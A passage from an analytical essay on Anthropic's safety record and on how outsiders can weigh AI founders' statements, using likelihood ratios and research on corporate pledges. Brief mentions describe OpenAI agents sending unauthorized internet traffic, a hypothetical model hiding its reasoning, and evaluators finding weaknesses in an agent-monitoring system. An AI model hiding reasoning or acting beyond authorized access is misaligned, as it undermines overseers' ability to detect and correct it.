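Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back, while Lifland is measuring how much time it gives the world. Accepting such a setback is good evidence that the founders mean what they say about danger, even if the delay does little to postpone that danger.

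### The people who left

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes his statement that the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in September, joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

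Benton left the safety team about two weeks before Coxon, and neither claimed that Anthropic was unusually careless. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon did not think the company was currently cutting corners on safety, but feared that competition could eventually force even a careful company to accept greater risks. Benton described colleagues who were terrified of what they were building but felt trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. He thought that even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, but that companies might break current competition law by agreeing to do so.

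These employees may have left because the company was abandoning its original model, as in the Stanford research on start-ups. But three people are a tiny share of 5,000, and researchers who leave quietly for a better-paid job don't make the news. Silence from former employees isn't good evidence either, since the critique summarized in *What could be more topical on the EAF* alleges that Anthropic's severance agreements once contained concealed clauses against criticizing the company, and that it backed off only after OpenAI was criticized for a similar practice.

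### The November statement and the defense

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organized and published on November 18, calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees, "quietly" weakening its pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The center's announcement added that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

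The signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several campaigners for an AI pause. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. People with such different aims can't all want Anthropic to be more cautious, and some probably object more to its influence over regulation and to the idea that one company should lead the field for everyone's good.

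Anthropic's documents support much of the first accusation. Amodei warns about recursive self-improvement, and his company has made it part of its research. He would reply that he wants a limit well short of full self-improvement and has begun to apply one. The word "quietly" is harder to defend, at least for the RSP, because Anthropic published the new version and Kaplan explained the change to a national magazine.

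Defenders can point out that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors. It received the highest overall grade, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's July index. Two of the institute's leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, still signed the November statement. That is consistent with the grade, because a company can be the best of a group and still fall short of what its product requires. Both Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ on existential safety, which covers preparation for the most extreme risks.

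The case for Anthropic also depends on what would happen without it. If the company had stopped in February instead of changing its policy, the industry would have lost a developer that held back a model for four months, invited METR to study its research and supported a safety law when few others would. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company still held to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center.

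The critics think this comparison leaves out Anthropic's effect on the AI race. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI or Google would have moved without Anthropic, so nobody can tell from the record which side is right about the company's overall effect.

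### Which belief predicted the company's conduct

Anthropic's founders feared catastrophe but also believed in staying at the frontier. A forecast based only on their fear would have been wrong about the RSP, the $500 billion in computing deals and the acceleration of the company's research, while one that also took the second belief seriously would have been right about all three. When the two beliefs conflicted, the belief in leading the field was usually the better predictor of the company's decisions.

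The exceptions are Anthropic's decisions to hold back Mythos, accept the loss of customers over its biological safeguards, and delay a training run. Each made the company less competitive, but not by enough to remove it from among the leaders. Based on this record, a forecaster should expect Anthropic to give up sales and weeks or months of its lead for safety, but not to stop competing while its rivals continue.

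The founders' belief in leading the field also predicts less than it seems to. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have all bought large amounts of computing power and tried to build the best models, though their founders gave different reasons. A forecaster who knew only that Anthropic was a frontier AI developer would have expected the same of it. Reading the founders' writing would have improved that forecast mainly where they had named a particular danger, such as bioweapons, mass surveillance or sales to companies controlled from China. In those cases Anthropic made decisions that cost it money and that its rivals often didn't make.

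## How much weight to give founders' statements when judging an AI developer

Anthropic's record suggests that a founder's specific statements deserve more weight than general ones. To judge other AI developers, an outsider needs a way to work out how much more.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a careful company is one that would delay a profitable release if its own tests showed a serious danger, and a careless company is one that would not. A founder's statement is evidence of care only if careful companies make it more often than careless ones do. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more often:

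likelihood ratio = share of careful companies that make the statement ÷ share of careless companies that make it

A likelihood ratio of 1 means a founder's statement is useless as evidence. To update an estimate, an outsider converts it to odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts the result back. A 30% chance that a company is careful equals odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by a ratio of 2 gives 0.86, which is a 46% chance.

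The table lists three pieces of evidence about one company, with invented numbers. Each row's percentages apply only to companies that have done everything in the rows above.

| Evidence | Careful companies | Careless companies | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the company is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 30% |
| The founder says AI could be catastrophic | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 34% |
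| The company makes a dated, measurable promise | 50% | 25% | 2 | 51% |
| The company keeps the promise at high cost | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |

The founder's warning barely changes the estimated probability that the company is careful, because most careless companies issue one too, perhaps to attract recruits. Silence would be more informative, since only 10% of careful companies stay silent, compared with 25% of careless ones. That likelihood ratio of 0.4 would lower the estimate from 30% to 15%.

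If keeping the promise never requires a sacrifice, the estimate stays at 51%. If it does require one and the company breaks the promise, the ratio is 40% to 90%, and the estimate falls to 31%, close to where it started.

Repeating a warning adds very little evidence, because a founder who has given it once will probably give it again. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would together be worth about as much as the kept promise, but ten interviews in which the same founder expresses the same fear are not independent.

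Nobody has measured these ratios for AI companies. At least one scorecard gives little credit for expressing general concern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 25% for "tone from the top", based on a passage acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophe.

### What makes a statement informative

Suppose a founder writes, "From March 1, I will hold back any model that scores above 20% on our bioweapons test, even if a rival releases one first, and an outside laboratory will publish the scores." A careless company would find this much harder to say than "we take safety seriously", because it could lose sales by keeping the promise and would be caught breaking it.

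The 20% threshold makes the promise specific, so the company can't reinterpret it later. Research on climate pledges suggests that specificity matters. In *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used a language model to compare precise and imprecise commitments in 14,584 annual reports. Companies with vaguer commitments tended to have faster-growing emissions, according to a summary of the research, *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*.

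When a promise has a deadline, outsiders know when to check whether it was kept, but if the deadline is distant, they have little to check for years. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, studied large companies that had promised to reach net zero emissions, mostly by 2050. They compared these companies with similar ones before and after the promise, and found little evidence of large or immediate cuts in emissions. The promises did come with improvements in some demanding management practices, but these often began before the company made the promise. Outsiders could have learned about the improvements by looking at the practices rather than the promise.

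Even a commitment with a nearer date helps only if someone checks whether it was kept. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 missed them and 320 stopped mentioning them without disclosing the result. Among the companies whose dropped targets the researchers could assess, 63% would have missed them. Ignoring dropped targets therefore makes companies look more reliable than they are.

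Companies also got better press and higher environmental ratings after announcing their targets, but Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty for missing them. If companies are rewarded immediately for making a promise and not penalised for breaking it, careless companies will make it as readily as careful ones, and its likelihood ratio will fall towards 1.

AI companies can also change a promise before anyone checks it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven frontier AI developers' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where developers published an account of a revision, it did not clearly identify 64% of the significant changes, and it did not mention 30% of them even in general terms. Developers were more likely to omit changes that weakened a commitment than changes that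 strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, dropped the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI speeding up research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Zhu also gives some support to the accusation that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly". Anthropic openly explained why it dropped its promise to pause, but its account of that revision did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 significant changes, and 27 of those did not appear at all. One was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. These counts depend on judgment. Claude models helped with the coding and carried out the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. Still, the omissions give outsiders who want to hold a founder to a promise a reason to save a dated copy of it.

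The invented promise also covers what the founder will do if a rival goes first, which matters because competition is the usual reason for abandoning caution. The founder must also have the power to keep the promise. Political parties provide the best evidence on power, because researchers have checked thousands of their promises. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, examined 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that governed alone kept the most pledges, and parties outside government kept far fewer. In coalitions, a party was more likely to keep a pledge if it led the government or if a partner had made a similar pledge. A founder whose investors control the board is weaker, like a junior coalition partner, and a promise that rivals have also made may be easier to keep.

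### From a belief to a checkable answer

Outsiders can't observe a founder's beliefs, but they can ask who has the authority to act. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want every AI developer to say publicly who inside the company can stop a dangerous decision, who checks from outside, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

They would accept an answer only if it named the person responsible for the decision, gave the date the arrangement took effect, included a number that someone else can measure, and described a procedure for stopping that the company has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested its procedure can say so instead.

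Suppose a developer says that a named head of research has been able to halt any training run since June 1, that colleagues challenged 40 decisions last quarter and got six of them changed, and that outside observers watched a successful test of the halt in September. Without knowing what the founder believes, an outsider could question the head of research, compare the numbers with the next quarter's, and ask the observers what they saw.

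Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops. Frequent stops might mean that the people in charge are vigilant, or that earlier work was poor.

They also want developers to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. OpenAI's engineers saw some of its agents' unauthorized internet traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If a company builds its next model faster than it can investigate such signs, it will have more and more unanswered questions. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period guarantees some time for checking, but a developer would also have to say in advance which checks it must finish before going ahead.

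The proposal is untested, and three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt it. They expect companies to manipulate the numbers, for example by starting to count building time late or defining the conditions for a stop so narrowly that they never apply. A careless company could also name someone who would never say no. The answers would make a founder's claims easier to check, but only a real conflict between safety and profit would show whether the named person uses the power to say no.

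### Past conduct, law, staff and evaluators

A company's past conduct is probably better evidence than anything its founder says. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with air pollution law. Sites with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. For an AI developer, the most informative part of the record is what it decided when safety threatened sales or its lead over rivals. AI developers have made few such decisions, though, and the people who made them may have left.

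Short and Toffel found that sites kept their promises more often when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. But they were also more likely to keep promises made without an explicit threat of punishment, so a voluntary pledge made before a scandal may deserve more weight than one made after it.

California now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to justify any material change within 30 days, and Illinois requires an annual independent audit. These laws make companies' conduct easier to check, but they don't require companies to keep their frameworks as strict as before. Zhu found no sign that companies described their revisions more fully after California's law took effect, though the comparison covers only eight revisions. Nobody has yet shown whether the new laws make AI companies safer.

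Departures of safety staff attract attention, but there seems to be no research on whether they predict a company's safety decisions. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers who had worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic quit publicly within about a week of each other in February. Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that OpenAI lost one of its top safety and policy executives in July. To interpret such departures, an outsider would need to know whether safety staff leave more often than their colleagues, and where they go. A researcher who joins a rival may only want better pay. A count of departures would also miss researchers who stay to argue for change, like some of those Curi (2026) described in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*.

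The views of ordinary employees have a better record. Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, identified words that were more common in Glassdoor reviews of companies that later broke the law than in reviews of similar companies that did not, then tested those words on separate data. The words helped predict violations even after the researchers accounted for company size, press coverage and past violations, and were especially useful for companies with little history of misconduct. Many AI developers are too young to have much history, so their employees' reviews could be valuable.

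People close to the decisions may notice problems first. *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* reports that employees' ratings of their company fell by 0.20 standard deviations while financial misconduct was under way, before it became public. The fall was concentrated among groups such as employees who were likely to be managers and those who worked in the same state as the headquarters. Both studies cover misconduct in general or financial fraud, so they provide only indirect evidence about dangerous AI releases.

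Outside evaluators can investigate AI safety directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes cases in which companies let evaluators work inside their offices. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

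Amodei and Altman have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. There are too few cases to test whether companies that give such access make safer decisions. But a careless company has more to hide, so offering access should be better evidence of care than writing an essay, provided that evaluators can choose what to examine and publish unfavorable findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months.

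Until better research exists, an outsider should give most weight to what a company did when safety required sacrifices, then to what evaluators and employees report from inside. Founders' statements are most useful for deciding what to check.

### Unforeseen situations and discouraged candor

Written promises cover only the situations someone foresaw. Suppose a company's internal model begins to hide its reasoning in a way no policy mentions. The founder may have to decide within hours whether to shut it down, and a founder who fears losing control of AI might decide differently from one who sees the behavior as an ordinary bug. On this view, judging founders only by their specific promises ignores their beliefs in the unforeseen situations where those beliefs matter most.

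Founders' beliefs matter more when there are no rules, but that doesn't make a general warning a better guide to what a founder will do. A founder who is afraid of a model might shut it down, or might keep it running for fear that a less careful rival would take the lead. An essay helps a forecaster if it shows which of these fears the founder puts first, as Anthropic's essays about staying at the frontier did. How the founder handled earlier surprises would be better evidence.

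Scoring statements may also teach companies to say less. The climate research shows how this could happen. Of the 88 companies that missed their 2020 climate targets, Jiang and colleagues found press coverage of only three, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan, all of which had admitted the failure. Around the time of the article, FedEx's shares did about 4% worse than expected, and Kraft Heinz's about 6% worse. Two companies are too few to show that the articles caused the underperformance, but other companies could easily conclude that keeping quiet is safer.

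Outsiders can reduce this incentive by treating a promise that disappears without explanation as broken, and by giving companies credit for admitting failure. This works only while careful companies keep talking. If harsh scoring made careful and careless companies equally silent, silence would no longer distinguish them. Laws that require every company to disclose the same facts would help, because a company couldn't improve its score by saying nothing. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every significant change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthened or weakened it.

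Scoring could also encourage companies to make precise promises to do what they already do. A scorer would therefore have to judge what the company would have done without the promise, which is hard to do from outside.

### A study that could settle the question

To find out whether founders' statements predict safety decisions, researchers would first need a list of companies that weren't chosen for their fame. They could include every company that raised money in certain years to make medical devices, self-driving vehicles or advanced AI, even those that soon failed. Dietz and Hastreiter avoided a similar problem by using a list based on companies' size and emissions, not on whether they volunteered information.

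The researchers would then collect everything the founders had said publicly before a fixed date, and save copies. People who did not know what the companies later did would code each statement for concern about danger, specificity, deadlines, views on rivals and the founder's power to act. These coders would need clear instructions, because when Wang and colleagues scored AI companies' promises to the White House, vague wording was a main source of disagreement between the two scorers. Removing names from the statements would also help, because a coder who recognized Stockton Rush would already know that his submersible imploded.

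Researchers must also choose in advance which decisions to study, and use records that companies can't easily withhold. For medical devices, they could measure how many days passed between the first reports of a serious fault and a recall. For self-driving cars, they could check whether a company removed a safety driver before meeting its own published conditions. Companies that failed before facing any such decision would stay in the data with no decision recorded, so that readers could see how many there were.

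The researchers would first forecast each safety decision from the company's industry, regulation, funding and past conduct. They would then add the founder's statements and check whether the forecasts improved for companies they had not used to build the model. They would repeat the test with employees' reviews and, as a comparison group, with statements by hired chief executives.

If the real difference were the same as in the weak case among the 40 invented firms (50% against 30%), the study would need about 190 companies facing the same decision, split equally between the two groups. That would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Zhu counted only 12 developers with published frameworks for catastrophic AI risk, so most of the evidence would have to come from other industries. Researchers could then test separately whether the pattern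 holds for AI companies.

Better forecasts would not show that a founder's beliefs caused the decisions. To test that, researchers could study companies whose founder died prematurely, as Kim and Kim did, and check whether those that lost a safety-minded founder became less careful than similar companies whose safety-minded founders survived.
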